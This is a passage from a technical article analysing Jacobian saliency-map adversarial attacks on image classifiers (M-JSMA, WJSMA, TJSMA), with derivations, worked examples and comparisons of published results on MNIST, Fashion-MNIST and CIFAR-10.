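| 4 | 0.5 | −0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 |

Raising pixels 1 and 2 would favor the true class, so the attacker wants to lower them and raise pixels 3 and 4. M-JSMA adds the derivatives for each of the six pairs of pixels and squares each sum.

| Pair | $\alpha$ for $y$ | $\alpha$ for A | $\alpha$ for B | Highest score | Move |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.2500 | Lower both |
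| 1 and 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.15 | 0.0225 | Lower both |
| 1 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.02 | −0.22 | 0.0484 | Lower both |
| 2 and 3 | −0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.0025 | Raise both |
| 2 and 4 | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.0100 | Lower both |
| 3 and 4 | −0.35 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.1225 | Raise both |

The attack chooses the first pair by a wide margin and tries to lower both pixels. Pixel 1 is already at 0, so it doesn't change. Pixel 2 falls from 0.6 to 0. If the derivatives remain constant, this lowers $F_y$ by $0.20 \times 0.6 = 0.12$, although the sum used to choose the pair was 0.50. The probabilities are now 0.48 for $y$, 0.39 for A and 0.13 for B, so the classifier is still correct.

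Both pixels are now 0, so they leave the domain. Only pixels 3 and 4 remain for the second iteration. Raising them to 1 changes the probabilities to 0.23, 0.61 and 0.16, and the attack succeeds after two iterations and three changed pixels.

An attack that only raises pixels does better here. NT-JSMA and JSMA with A as its target both pick pixels 3 and 4 in the first iteration, after which the probabilities are 0.35, 0.52 and 0.13. Lowering pixel 2 while raising pixel 3 would also work, leaving the true class at 0.28 and A at 0.55. M-JSMA gives that pair its lowest score because it only scores changes that move both pixels in the same direction.

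The numbers are invented, but the published algorithm allows such a step. The domain initially contains every feature, and the algorithm checks whether a feature is at 0 or 1 only after changing it. On dark images like MNIST digits, it can score many pixels for a decrease when they are already at 0. Each time M-JSMA selects one of them, it also loses the chance to increase that pixel later, when the derivatives may have changed.

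An attack that only raises pixels can avoid the equivalent problem by removing white pixels at the start, as CleverHans does. M-JSMA cannot do the same with black pixels because it may need to raise them. It would have to exclude them only from the maps for lowering. Combey and colleagues' weighted form of M-JSMA excludes both black and white pixels from the search, which also stops the attack from turning a black pixel white.

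Wiyatno and Xu treat the L0 distance as a measure of speed when steps are full, because each iteration changes two features. But an iteration that selects a black pixel to lower changes only one feature, or none. The L0 distance can therefore understate the number of iterations for M-JSMA and for the attacks that lower pixels, unless the program that produced the published results skipped these empty moves.

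### Results with full steps

Wiyatno and Xu trained three classifiers, with test accuracies of 99.53% on MNIST, 92.38% on Fashion-MNIST and 84.53% on CIFAR-10. As in their comparison of logits and probabilities, they did not cap changes and, for targeted attacks, counted only the easiest target for each image. The table gives the average L0 distances for the probability versions.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
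| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA, raising | 16.9 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| NT-JSMA, raising | 17.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| JSMA, lowering | 18.5 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| NT-JSMA, lowering | 19.7 | 33.2 | 19.6 |
| M-JSMA | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

Every attack succeeded on at least 99.9% of the images. Without a cap, these rates mostly show that an attack will eventually succeed, so the comparison depends on the distances.

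NT-JSMA changed between 0.7 and 3.0 more features than JSMA in the same direction. Wiyatno and Xu describe this as one or two extra iterations, but each iteration changes two features, so the increase is closer to a third to one and a half iterations. This is small compared with the savings from replacing nine runs with one. On MNIST, the raising version of JSMA needs about 8.5 iterations for its easiest target. Finding that target by running all nine attacks side by side and stopping at the first success takes about 76 iterations in total, while NT-JSMA needs about 8.8.

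The final class probabilities fit the idea that NT-JSMA spreads its effect over several rival classes. Wiyatno and Xu measured the entropy of these probabilities, $-\sum_k F_k \log F_k$, which is 0 when one class has all the probability and grows as the classes share it more evenly. In all six comparisons, the entropy was 0.05 to 0.08 higher for NT-JSMA than for JSMA. On MNIST, for example, raising pixels gave 0.64 for NT-JSMA and 0.58 for JSMA. This difference is small, as is the difference in features changed.

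M-JSMA has the lowest L0 distance only on MNIST, where it changes two fewer features than the raising version of JSMA. It changes 1.7 more on Fashion-MNIST and 2.4 more on CIFAR-10. The pattern is the same on the distilled versions of these networks, trained at a temperature of 1, where M-JSMA changed 3.8 fewer features than the raising version on MNIST, but 1.3 more on Fashion-MNIST and 3.6 more on CIFAR-10. The advantage on MNIST and the disadvantage on the other two datasets are therefore unlikely to be accidents of one network.

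M-JSMA can change more features than JSMA despite having more options at every step, because JSMA's figures come from nine complete attacks per image, with the best one selected afterwards. M-JSMA makes a single attack and has to choose a class at each iteration, before it is clear which will be easiest to reach. It may strengthen one rival class in the first iteration and a different one in the second. Its score also measures the predicted effect of a step, not the remaining distance to a wrong answer.

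Outside MNIST, M-JSMA barely improves on NT-JSMA either, changing 0.1 fewer features than the raising version on both Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The search over classes adds less than it appears to, because the changes in the class probabilities sum to zero. If a move lowers the true class's probability by 0.10, the rivals gain 0.10 between them, and one rival can gain more than that only if the others lose some. When all the rivals gain, the true class has the largest change and the highest score, so M-JSMA makes the same kind of move as NT-JSMA. It follows a rival's map only when the move also takes probability from the remaining rivals. The freedom to choose a direction is probably the more useful addition, though Wiyatno and Xu did not test the two separately.

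M-JSMA had the lowest L2 distance of the five attacks on MNIST (3.04) but the highest on Fashion-MNIST (3.42), where the version of JSMA that lowers pixel values had 2.89. On CIFAR-10, M-JSMA's distance was 2.16, well above the lowering version's 1.59. Wiyatno and Xu attribute the good L2 results for lowering to the dark backgrounds of most images. A dark pixel can't be lowered much, so lowering it changes the image only slightly. This explanation fits the Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 results, but on MNIST, the darkest of the three datasets, lowering gave slightly larger L2 distances than raising.

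M-JSMA spares the attacker from choosing a target class or a direction of change, and the table shows that it comes within about three features of the best alternative on every dataset. This is a more modest advantage than Wiyatno and Xu claim when they conclude that M-JSMA inherits the benefits of all the other versions. The benefit may be larger when the number of changes is capped. In tests by Combey and colleagues on traffic signs, where at most 3.7% of features could be changed, M-JSMA succeeded on 98.44% of images and NT-JSMA on 91.35%.

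### Results with small steps

Wiyatno and Xu repeated the test with $\theta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.5$, so each step changed a feature by a tenth of the full range, and no feature changed by more than half the range in total. The table gives the average L0 distance, with the success rate in brackets.

| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA, raising | 41.6 (100%) | 30.4 (99.9%) | 23.6 (100%) |
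| NT-JSMA, raising | 36.5 (99.9%) | 32.5 (99.5%) | 26.3 (99.3%) |
| JSMA, lowering | 44.7 (80.3%) | 48.5 (99.2%) | 22.8 (100%) |
| NT-JSMA, lowering | 34.6 (54.2%) | 48.6 (94.5%) | 24.9 (96.2%) |
| M-JSMA | 31.5 (98.2%) | 30.3 (99.5%) | 23.3 (98.4%) |

With small steps, the attack changes more features but changes each one less. M-JSMA changed about twice as many features on MNIST as with full steps, but its average L2 distance fell from 3.04 to 1.71. On Fashion-MNIST it fell from 3.42 to 0.60, and on CIFAR-10 from 2.16 to 0.54. These were the lowest L2 distances of any attack tested on all three datasets, although on Fashion-MNIST the raising version of JSMA was only 0.01 higher.

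M-JSMA looks stronger here than in the first test, but it also failed more often than the raising version of JSMA. If the averages leave out failed attempts, they exclude some of the hardest images. If each failure had taken twice the average number of changes and been included, M-JSMA's figures would rise to about 32.1, 30.5 and 23.7. It would still have a clear lead on MNIST, but it would lose its tiny leads over the raising version of JSMA on the other two datasets. On CIFAR-10, the lowering version of JSMA already has a lower L0 distance than M-JSMA and a perfect success rate.

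The limit on how far a pixel can move shows most clearly when NT-JSMA lowers MNIST pixels, where it succeeds only 54.2% of the time. The attack can dim a white stroke to mid-grey but cannot erase it, and the background is already black. M-JSMA has the same limit but can also brighten the background. Its 98.2% success rate shows that being able to change pixels in both directions helps when one direction has little room left.

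Surprisingly, the raising version of NT-JSMA changed 36.5 features on MNIST, fewer than the 41.6 that JSMA changed for its easiest target. The likely reason is that Wiyatno and Xu defined the easiest target as the one that took the fewest iterations, not the one with the fewest changed features. These are the same target with full steps, but may differ with small steps because an attack can spend several iterations on the same pixel.

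For the same reason, these L0 distances do not measure speed well. A feature may take five steps to reach its limit, and the paper links L0 to speed only when the attack takes full steps. Yet it describes M-JSMA's convergence in this test as "stellar" without reporting the number of iterations.

### The conflicting figures in the 2019 review

A year later, Wiyatno and Xu published the full-step results again in the review they wrote with two colleagues. The untargeted figures are identical to the originals, but the targeted ones are far higher.

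| Attack | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA, raising (2018) | 16.9 | 17.0 | 15.0 |
| JSMA, raising (2019) | 34.8 | 93.1 | 34.7 |
| JSMA, lowering (2018) | 18.5 | 31.1 | 16.6 |
| JSMA, lowering (2019) | 32.1 | 82.2 | 36.9 |
| NT-JSMA, raising (both) | 17.6 | 18.8 | 17.5 |
| M-JSMA (both) | 14.9 | 18.7 | 17.4 |

The new figures reverse the main conclusion from 2018, which was that dropping the target brought "minor added inefficiencies". In 2019, Wiyatno and colleagues write that NT-JSMA was much faster than even the fastest targeted attacks on all three datasets, and that M-JSMA was faster still. (On Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, M-JSMA's lead over the raising version of NT-JSMA remains 0.1 features.) They do not mention the earlier figures or explain the change.

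Both texts describe the same rule for the targeted attack, which is to count only the target class that took the fewest iterations. Under this rule, the two sets of targeted figures cannot both be right for the same networks.

The two tables must describe different sets of altered images, because a counting mistake would not fully explain the difference. If one table had counted pairs of features and the other single features, the figures would differ by a factor of two. That roughly fits MNIST and CIFAR-10, but on Fashion-MNIST the factor is 5.5. The L2 distances also rose, from 3.26 to 4.32 for the raising version on MNIST and from 3.17 to 6.12 on Fashion-MNIST.

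The most plausible explanation is that the review averaged over all the target classes, or picked one at random for each image, and kept the old description. This is an inference, since neither text says so, but several other results point to it:

- **The 2015 average.** The review divides 34.8 by the 784 pixels of a digit, gets 4.4%, and presents this as confirmation of the figure from Papernot and colleagues. Their 4.02% is an average over all nine wrong digits. An attack that counted only the easiest digit should come out well below it. (The 2015 test used logits and a cap, so the match cannot be exact.)
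- **An independent test.** The 2018 figure for MNIST almost matches the 17 changes that Carlini and Wagner found for the easiest target. The 2019 figure is closer to their 45 for a random one.
- **The size of the gap.** If the easiest targeted attack really needed 93.1 changes on Fashion-MNIST, NT-JSMA would be reaching some wrong class with a fifth of the changes that JSMA needs to reach any of them. Both attacks follow similar gradients, so such a large difference would be surprising.

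The CIFAR-10 figures fit less well. The review's 34.7 is much nearer to Carlini and Wagner's 25 for the easiest target than to their 110 for a random one. The gap may be even smaller, because their classifier was only 80% accurate and they note that an image misclassified from the start needs no changes in an easiest-target test. If their average includes such images, the figure for correctly classified ones would be about 31. But the 2018 figure of 15.0 then looks low, so Carlini and Wagner's results do not clearly support either table. The networks also differ, and small differences in training can alter these distances considerably.

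The same doubt applies to the 2018 logit results, where the raising version of NT-JSMA changed 20.0 features on MNIST, compared with 52.0 for JSMA.

### Easiest target or average target

The two ways of counting measure different things. Comparing NT-JSMA with JSMA's easiest target tests two methods of causing any misclassification. JSMA tries every wrong class and keeps the best result, while NT-JSMA directly lowers the true class's score. In the 2018 table, NT-JSMA changes up to three more features but needs one run instead of nine.

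The difference between NT-JSMA's results and an average over targets mostly reflects how much harder the targeted goal is. The untargeted attack can stop as soon as the classifier predicts any wrong class, while the targeted attack must continue until the classifier predicts a particular one, even if it already misclassifies the input.

Any targeted attack needs fewer changes for the easiest target class than for a random one, with no change to its algorithm. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack, which starts with all pixels open to change and narrows them down, altered 8.5 pixels on MNIST for the easiest target and 16 for a random one. On CIFAR-10 it altered 5.9 and 13. Choosing the easiest class roughly halved the number of changes. In the 2019 table, NT-JSMA changes about half as many features as the raising version of JSMA on the same two datasets. If the review did average over targets, its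 figures are not evidence that lowering the true class is a better way to choose pixels.

The gap on Fashion-MNIST would then reflect how much more alike some of its classes are than others. The dataset includes T-shirts, shirts, pullovers and coats, which look similar at 28 by 28 pixels, along with bags and several kinds of shoe. Turning a shirt into a coat may take a few pixels, while turning it into a sandal may take a hundred or more. An average over targets includes hard targets like the sandal, which an untargeted attack can almost always avoid.

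The review's claim that untargeted attacks are much faster can still be true for an attacker who wants any error and would otherwise have to try all nine targets, because NT-JSMA saves most of that work. But this saving comes from running the attack fewer times, and it already follows from the 2018 figures. An attacker who needs one particular wrong class cannot replace JSMA with NT-JSMA or M-JSMA, however few pixels they change.

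## Weighting each class by its probability

The logit version of JSMA gives every non-target class the same influence on the saliency map, including classes to which the classifier assigns almost no probability. Combey and colleagues addressed this with a weighted attack, WJSMA, published in *Machine Learning and Knowledge Extraction* in November 2020. WJSMA still uses derivatives of the logits, but multiplies each non-target class's derivative by that class's current probability before summing. On their MNIST test images, this change raised the success rate from 87% to 97%.

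### What "probabilistic" means

The word "probabilistic" in the paper's title refers only to the softmax outputs $F_k$, which serve as weights. WJSMA draws no random numbers, so given the same network, image and target, it changes the same pixels in the same order every time.

*Stochastic sparse adversarial attacks* (Césaire, Schott and colleagues, 2020) introduces an attack that does use chance. The paper shares an author, Hatem Hajri, with the WJSMA paper, and describes JSMA and WJSMA as deterministic. The new attack picks a feature by a fixed rule, then tries raising it by several random amounts, usually ten. It runs the classifier on all the resulting images and keeps the one with the highest target probability. Two runs can therefore produce different images.

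### The case against equal weights

Combey and colleagues consider a classifier that assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.49 and 0.01 to its first three classes and 0 to the rest. The attacker wants class 2. JSMA looks for pixels that lower the summed logits of all the other classes, but a probability that is already 0 cannot fall further. They conclude that the derivatives of classes with zero probability should not affect which pixels are chosen. They would also give class 1 more weight than class 3, because the target can gain up to 0.5 in probability from class 1 but only 0.01 from class 3.

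(A softmax output is never exactly 0, so a zero here stands for a probability too small to matter.)

The paper gives no derivatives for this example. Suppose there are four classes and two candidate pixels, with these logit derivatives:

| | Class 1 | Class 2 (target) | Class 3 | Class 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Pixel a | −1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Pixel b | 0 | 1 | 0 | −3 |

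The weighted $\beta$ is the sum, over the non-target classes, of each class's derivative multiplied by its probability.

| | α | β | JSMA score | Weighted β | WJSMA score | Derivative of log F₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pixel a | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| Pixel b | 1 | −3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |

Both pixels raise the target's logit at the same rate. Pixel a also lowers class 1, the only class ahead of the target, but JSMA rejects it because it raises class 4. JSMA gives pixel b a score of 3 for lowering class 4, which does not help the attack. WJSMA ignores class 4, so it accepts pixel a and rejects pixel b. The logarithm of the target's probability (last column) rises about twice as fast with pixel a as with pixel b.

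The fact that a class at zero cannot fall explains what is wrong with pixel b's score, but not pixel a's, because pixel a raises class 4 and a class at zero has plenty of room to rise. Class 4 should be ignored there because of the softmax. The derivative of $F_k$ contains $F_k$ as a factor, so the probability of a very unlikely class barely changes in either direction when the image changes slightly.

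WJSMA also corrects both errors in the earlier three-class example. The logit version accepted a pixel that helped the true class more than the target. That pixel's weighted $\beta$ is 1.76, so WJSMA rejects it. The pixel that the logit version wrongly rejected has a weighted $\beta$ of −0.87, so WJSMA accepts it, with a score of 0.87.

### Deriving the map

The attacker wants to raise $F_t$, and raising its logarithm amounts to the same thing. From the definition of the softmax,

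$$\log F_t = Z_t - \log \sum_j e^{Z_j}$$

The derivative of the last term is an average of the logit derivatives, in which each class has the weight $e^{Z_k} / \sum_j e^{Z_j}$. This weight is the class's probability $F_k$, so

$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i} - \sum_k F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The sum includes the target, with weight $F_t$. Moving that part into the first term separates the target from the other classes:

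$$\frac{\partial \log F_t}{\partial x_i} = (1 - F_t)\,\alpha_i - \beta^W_i, \qquad \beta^W_i = \sum_{k \neq t} F_k \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is still the derivative of the target's logit, and $\beta^W_i$ is the weighted $\beta$ from the table.

Everything so far is exact. The next two steps are design choices. Combey and colleagues treat the two terms as separate goals, a large first term and a small second one, and require $\alpha_i > 0$ and $\beta^W_i < 0$. They then multiply the two quantities, as JSMA does. The factor $1 - F_t$ is the same for every feature, so leaving it out does not change the ranking. The one-feature map for raising pixels is

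$$S^W_i = -\alpha_i\,\beta^W_i \ \text{ when } \alpha_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta^W_i < 0, \qquad S^W_i = 0 \ \text{ in every other case.}$$

The journal version correctly describes this as "one way" to maximise the derivative, because the algebra doesn't require the sign conditions or the product.

If $\alpha_i$ is positive and $\beta^W_i$ is negative, both terms of the derivative are positive, so a small increase in the feature must raise the target's probability. JSMA lacks this guarantee. The conditions are not necessary, however, because many features that fail a condition would also raise the probability.

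For a pair of features $p$ and $q$, WJSMA adds the two values of each quantity before applying the conditions:

$$\alpha_{pq} = \alpha_p + \alpha_q, \qquad \beta^W_{pq} = \beta^W_p + \beta^W_q, \qquad \text{score} = -\alpha_{pq}\,\beta^W_{pq}$$

The attack reverses both conditions when it lowers pixel values. The rest of the loop is the same as in JSMA, except that the published listings start by excluding features already at the maximum. The listing for pairs removes only the chosen pair from the domain, which, taken literally, would let a pixel that is already white be chosen again in a new pair. Combey and colleagues ran a program adapted from the CleverHans code, which drops both pixels, so the listing is probably loosely written.

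The paper's notation differs between versions. The journal version uses $Z_k$ for logits and $F_k$ for probabilities, but another version uses $F_k$ for logits and $p_k$ for probabilities. That version's pair formula also mistakenly has the target's derivative inside the weighted sum, where the other classes' derivatives should be. As written, the formula would rank pairs by $\alpha_{pq}$ alone.

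The targeted attack always uses logits. In *probabilistic jsma*, the paper's code repository, the setting that switches between logits and probabilities applies only to the untargeted attacks.

### What the weights do during an attack

The motivating example is unusual because the target class is already almost as probable as the leading class. Most attacks start from an input that the classifier assigns to one class with high probability. For three MNIST test digits, Papernot and colleagues report outputs of 0.99 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, after rounding values below one in a million to 0.

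In such a case, $\beta^W_i$ is almost equal to the derivative of the true class's logit. WJSMA starts by selecting pixels that raise the target and lower the true class, and gives almost no weight to the other eight digits. JSMA weights all nine non-target classes equally, so those eight digits have eight-ninths of the weight in its sum.

The imbalance remains large even when the network is less confident. By default, *probabilistic jsma* trains its models with label smoothing of 0.1, which trains the network to be slightly less than fully certain. With ten classes, the usual formula gives the correct class a training label of 0.91 and each wrong class 0.01. If the network's outputs match these labels, the true class holds 92% of the total weight in $\beta^W$, compared with 11% in JSMA's $\beta$.

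WJSMA updates the weights at every iteration. If a digit other than the original or the target gains probability, its weight grows, and the attack favours pixels that keep that probability down. Combey and colleagues plot one attack that turns a 1 into a 5, in which WJSMA lowers the probability of the 1 and raises that of the 5 much sooner than JSMA does.

JSMA counts all the non-target classes equally, while WJSMA concentrates on the likely ones. The weights therefore make the classes' influence less balanced, although Combey and colleagues say that they make the maps more balanced, and Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeat this description in *FastJSMA*.

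The weights make no difference when all the non-target classes have the same probability, because they then multiply every feature's $\beta$ by the same number. With two classes, there is only one non-target class, so WJSMA always chooses the same pixels as JSMA. Like JSMA, it multiplies $\alpha$ by $\beta$, so in the earlier two-class example it also passes over the pair that would have reached the target in a single iteration.

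### Where the product and the derivative disagree

The derivation starts from the derivative of $\log F_t$, but the map ranks pixels by a product, which can give a different ranking. In an example with the same probabilities as before, where $F_t = 0.49$, four new pixels affect only the target and class 1.

| Pixel | α | Derivative of class 1's logit | Weighted β | WJSMA score | Derivative of log Fₜ |
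| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c | 1 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1.51 |
| d | 4 | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 2.14 |
| e | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.94 |
| f | −1 | −6 | −3 | 0 | 2.49 |

The one-feature map selects pixel c, which has the smallest derivative of the four. Pixel d has a lower score because the product, as in JSMA, favours pixels whose two effects are about equal. But pixel c closes the gap between the logits of classes 1 and 2 most slowly, at a rate of 3, compared with 4.2 for d, 3.8 for e and 5 for f.

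Pixels e and f score zero because each fails one of the sign conditions. The weighting makes these conditions more sensible, but they are still hard cut-offs. Pixel e raises the target four times as fast as pixel c, but a weighted $\beta$ of 0.1 is enough to exclude it.

Searching over pairs reduces the problem. The best of the six pairs here is d and f, with $\alpha = 3$, a weighted $\beta$ of −3.1 and a score of 9.3. These two pixels also have the largest derivatives, so choosing by product and choosing by derivative now give the same result. This may partly explain why Combey and colleagues got better results from pairs.

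They do not always agree, however. If the search domain contained two pixels like c, two like d and nothing else, the possible pairs would be:

| Pair | α | Weighted β | WJSMA score | Derivative of log Fₜ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two like c | 2 | −2 | 4 | 3.02 |
| One of each | 5 | −1.1 | 5.5 | 3.65 |
| Two like d | 8 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 4.28 |

WJSMA would choose one pixel of each kind and give its lowest score to the pair that raises the target's probability fastest.

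### The link to the probability version

An attacker could skip the product and choose the pixel with the largest derivative of $\log F_t$, the quantity from which WJSMA's derivation starts. This is equivalent to an existing attack, the one-pixel probability version of JSMA, which uses the derivative of $F_t$. The derivative of $F_t$ is $F_t$ times the derivative of $\log F_t$, and $F_t$ is the same for every feature within an iteration, so both derivatives rank the pixels in the same order. Combey and colleagues do not make this comparison.

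Written with the same logit derivatives, the three attacks differ as follows when they raise one pixel at a time:

| Attack | Ranks pixels by | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JSMA, logits | $-\alpha_i\,\beta_i$ | $\alpha_i > 0$ and $\beta_i < 0$ |
| WJSMA | $-\alpha_i\,\beta^W_i$ | $\alpha_i > 0$ and $\beta^W_i < 0$ |
| JSMA, probabilities | $(1 - F_t)\,\alpha_i - \beta^W_i$ | The whole expression is above 0 |

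The weights $F_k$ thus restore information that the logit map lacks but the derivatives of the probabilities contain. Papernot and colleagues lost this information when they differentiated the layer before the softmax.

WJSMA has one advantage over the probability version on very confident networks, because its score does not contain the tiny factor $F_t$. At the start of an attack, the true class has a weight close to 1, so $\beta^W_i$ is not scaled down to a tiny value. But an attacker can get the same benefit without the product by computing $(1 - F_t)\,\alpha_i - \beta^W_i$ directly from the logits.

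Like the probability version, that alternative would avoid the pair search. WJSMA's product still requires the search, and Gao and colleagues note that WJSMA needs as much computation as JSMA, an amount that grows with the square of the number of pixels.

Combey and colleagues' own results for untargeted attacks support the derivation. The same algebra applies there, with the true class in place of the target and the aim of lowering its probability. They attacked a network trained to imitate a traffic-sign classifier and changed a fixed share of the features in each image. At 1% of the features, the success rates on that network were:

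| | Without weights | With weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logits | 65.9% | 75.4% |
| Probabilities | 75.3% | 77.1% |

Adding weights to the logit version raised its success rate almost exactly to that of the unweighted probability version. The two also stayed within 1.1 percentage points of each other at 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%. The weights raised the probability version's success rate much less, which is expected if its derivatives already carry most of the same information. The results also suggest that WJSMA's product does little harm in practice, at least when the attack searches over pairs.

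This is less certain for targeted attacks. Wiyatno and Xu found that the probability version changed far fewer features than the unweighted logit version, which fits the derivation, but an earlier comparison on CIFAR-10 had the opposite result. The derivation shows which pixel raises the target's probability fastest at the current image, but an attack that chooses pixels this way won't necessarily need the fewest overall.

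Césaire and colleagues choose features without using the product. Their rule for raising a feature multiplies the derivative of $F_t$ by how far the feature can still rise, and needs no separate conditions on $\alpha$ and $\beta$. They derive it from the expected value of $F_t$ after a small random increase in one feature. To a first approximation, that expected value depends only on the derivative of $F_t$ and the typical size of the increase.

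### Local derivatives and full steps

Like JSMA, WJSMA uses local derivatives to choose full steps, but the probabilities, and therefore the weights, can change a lot during one step.

If the logits changed at a constant rate, the target's probability after raising feature $i$ by an amount $\Delta$ would be

$$F_t' = \frac{F_t\, e^{\Delta \alpha_i}}{\sum_k F_k\, e^{\Delta\, \partial Z_k / \partial x_i}}$$

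In the first example, changing pixel a from black to white would raise $F_2$ from 0.49 to 0.87, while the derivative at the starting point predicts 0.98. Changing pixel b would raise $F_2$ to 0.72. Class 2 would win with either pixel, so JSMA's inferior choice would still succeed here.

A full step can also lower the target's probability when a small step would raise it. Pixel g, for example, has logit derivatives of −1, 1, 6 and 0 for the four classes. Class 3's logit rises quickly, but its probability is only 0.01, so it adds 0.06 to the weighted $\beta$, which comes to −0.44. WJSMA therefore gives pixel g a score of 0.44, close to pixel a's 0.5. Raising pixel g from black to white would increase class 3's probability from 0.01 to 0.73 and reduce the target's from 0.49 to 0.24.

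JSMA would reject pixel g, because its unweighted $\beta$ is 5. Counting every class equally led to the wrong decision on pixel a, but here it gives some protection against an unlikely class that is about to become likely. The probability version has the same weakness as WJSMA, since its derivative of $\log F_2$ is 0.95 for pixel g, close to the 1.01 for pixel a. Both attacks would account for class 3 at the next iteration, when its probability is high, but by then they would have used a pixel and moved away from the target.

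The slope of 6 is deliberately extreme, and real logits do not change at a constant rate. Still, a class's current probability reliably indicates its importance only when the step is small.

A pixel may also be unable to make a full step. If pixel a starts at 0.9, it can rise by only 0.1, and $F_2$ reaches 0.54 instead of 0.87. WJSMA's score is 0.5 in both cases because the formula does not include the pixel's current value.

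## Weighting each pixel by the room left to change it

Combey and colleagues' second variant, the Taylor version (TJSMA), takes a pixel's current value into account. It keeps the class weights and also multiplies each derivative by how far the pixel's value can still move.

### The map and its name

When the attack raises features, that distance is $1 - x_i$, and the two quantities in the map become

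$$\alpha^T_i = (1 - x_i)\,\frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \beta^T_i = (1 - x_i) \sum_{k \neq t} F_k\, \frac{\partial Z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

The sign conditions and the product are the same as before:

$$S^T_i = -\alpha^T_i\,\beta^T_i \ \text{ when } \alpha^T_i > 0 \text{ and } \beta^T_i < 0, \qquad S^T_i = 0 \ \text{ in every other case.}$$

When the attack lowers features, $x_i$, the distance to the minimum, replaces $1 - x_i$, and both conditions reverse. The rest of the loop is the same as WJSMA's.

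The name comes from the first-order Taylor estimate, which predicts the effect of a change by multiplying the derivative by the size of the change:

$$Z_t(x_i + \Delta) \approx Z_t(x_i) + \Delta\, \frac{\partial Z_t}{\partial x_i}$$

A full step moves a feature by $1 - x_i$, so $\alpha^T_i$ is the estimated rise in the target's logit. TJSMA therefore compares the estimated effects of the changes it can make, rather than the rates of change used by WJSMA.

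The room left to change a pixel matters because the L0 distance ignores the size of a change. Raising a pixel from 0.9 to 1 adds as much to the L0 distance as raising it from 0 to 1, but changes the pixel only a tenth as much. The argument would be weaker under the L2 distance, because the smaller change would also add less to the distance. The weighting factor steers the attack towards dark pixels, where the changes are largest and easiest to see.

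Pixel a from the previous section had a WJSMA score of 0.5. Suppose its intensity is 0.9 and the attack is choosing between it and a black pixel h, whose logit derivatives are −0.8 for class 1, 0.5 for the target and 0 for the others. The target's probability is again 0.49.

| Pixel | Value | Room to rise | WJSMA score | TJSMA score | Target's probability after a full step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
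| a | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.54 |
| h | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.77 |

WJSMA picks pixel a and TJSMA picks pixel h. (The last column assumes that the logits change at a constant rate.)

The factor $1 - x_i$ equals the actual change in a pixel only when the step is full, raising the pixel to 1. With $\theta = 0.1$, a pixel at 0 and a pixel at 0.8 both rise by 0.1, but their factors are 1 and 0.2. For these smaller steps, the right multiplier would be $\min(\theta, 1 - x_i)$. Combey and colleagues ran their tests with full steps, so the problem does not affect their results.

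The factor also gives more weight to large changes, for which a Taylor estimate is least reliable. Pixel g from the previous section lowers the target's probability when it goes from black to white, but would raise that probability to 0.54 if the pixel started at 0.9. TJSMA still scores the pixel much higher when it starts black (0.44) than when it starts at 0.9 (0.0044).

### Why the distance is squared

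Combey and colleagues motivate the factor with a tie. Two features have the same WJSMA score, one of them is very close to the maximum, and the attack should prefer the other. Any positive power of the distance would break the tie that way. They then describe TJSMA as maximising the product of two quantities, the distance $1 - x_i$ and the derivative of $\log F_t$. The distance appears once in that product, but in the map it appears in both $\alpha^T_i$ and $\beta^T_i$, so

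$$S^T_i = (1 - x_i)^2\, S^W_i$$

A pixel at 0.5 therefore keeps a quarter of its WJSMA score instead of half, and a pixel at 0.9 keeps a hundredth instead of a tenth. This makes no difference in the example above, since pixel a would also lose with a score of 0.05, but it can change the choice when the distances are less extreme. The next table assumes that the target's probability is still close to 0, so the derivative of $\log F_t$ is about $\alpha - \beta^W$.

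| Pixel | Value | α | Weighted β | WJSMA score | Score with distance once | TJSMA score | Estimated rise in log Fₜ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| u | 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| v | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| w | 0.5 | 4 | −0.1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.05 |

A single factor of $1 - x_i$ would select v over u, but TJSMA selects u, which has the larger estimated effect. The square is the right power because the score multiplies two derivatives, and each must be multiplied by the distance $1 - x_i$ to give an estimated effect. Taking the square root of every score leaves the ranking unchanged and gives $(1 - x_i)\sqrt{S^W_i}$, in which the distance appears only once, so the formula is closer to the paper's argument than it looks.

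The square leads TJSMA to wrongly select u over w, whose estimated effect is more than twice as large. A single factor would select w, but only because its smaller penalty for distance happens to offset the underlying fault, which is again the product's bias against unequal effects.

The rule of Césaire and colleagues contains only one derivative, so the distance appears only once. They also considered a weaker penalty in the ranking, $\sqrt{1 - x_i}$, which results from using the distance as the variance of the attack's random changes instead of the standard deviation. They report that the standard deviation worked slightly better, but give no figures, and the choice also affects how large the random changes are.

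### Nearly white pixels in a pair

TJSMA normally searches over pairs, and the distances then go inside the sums:

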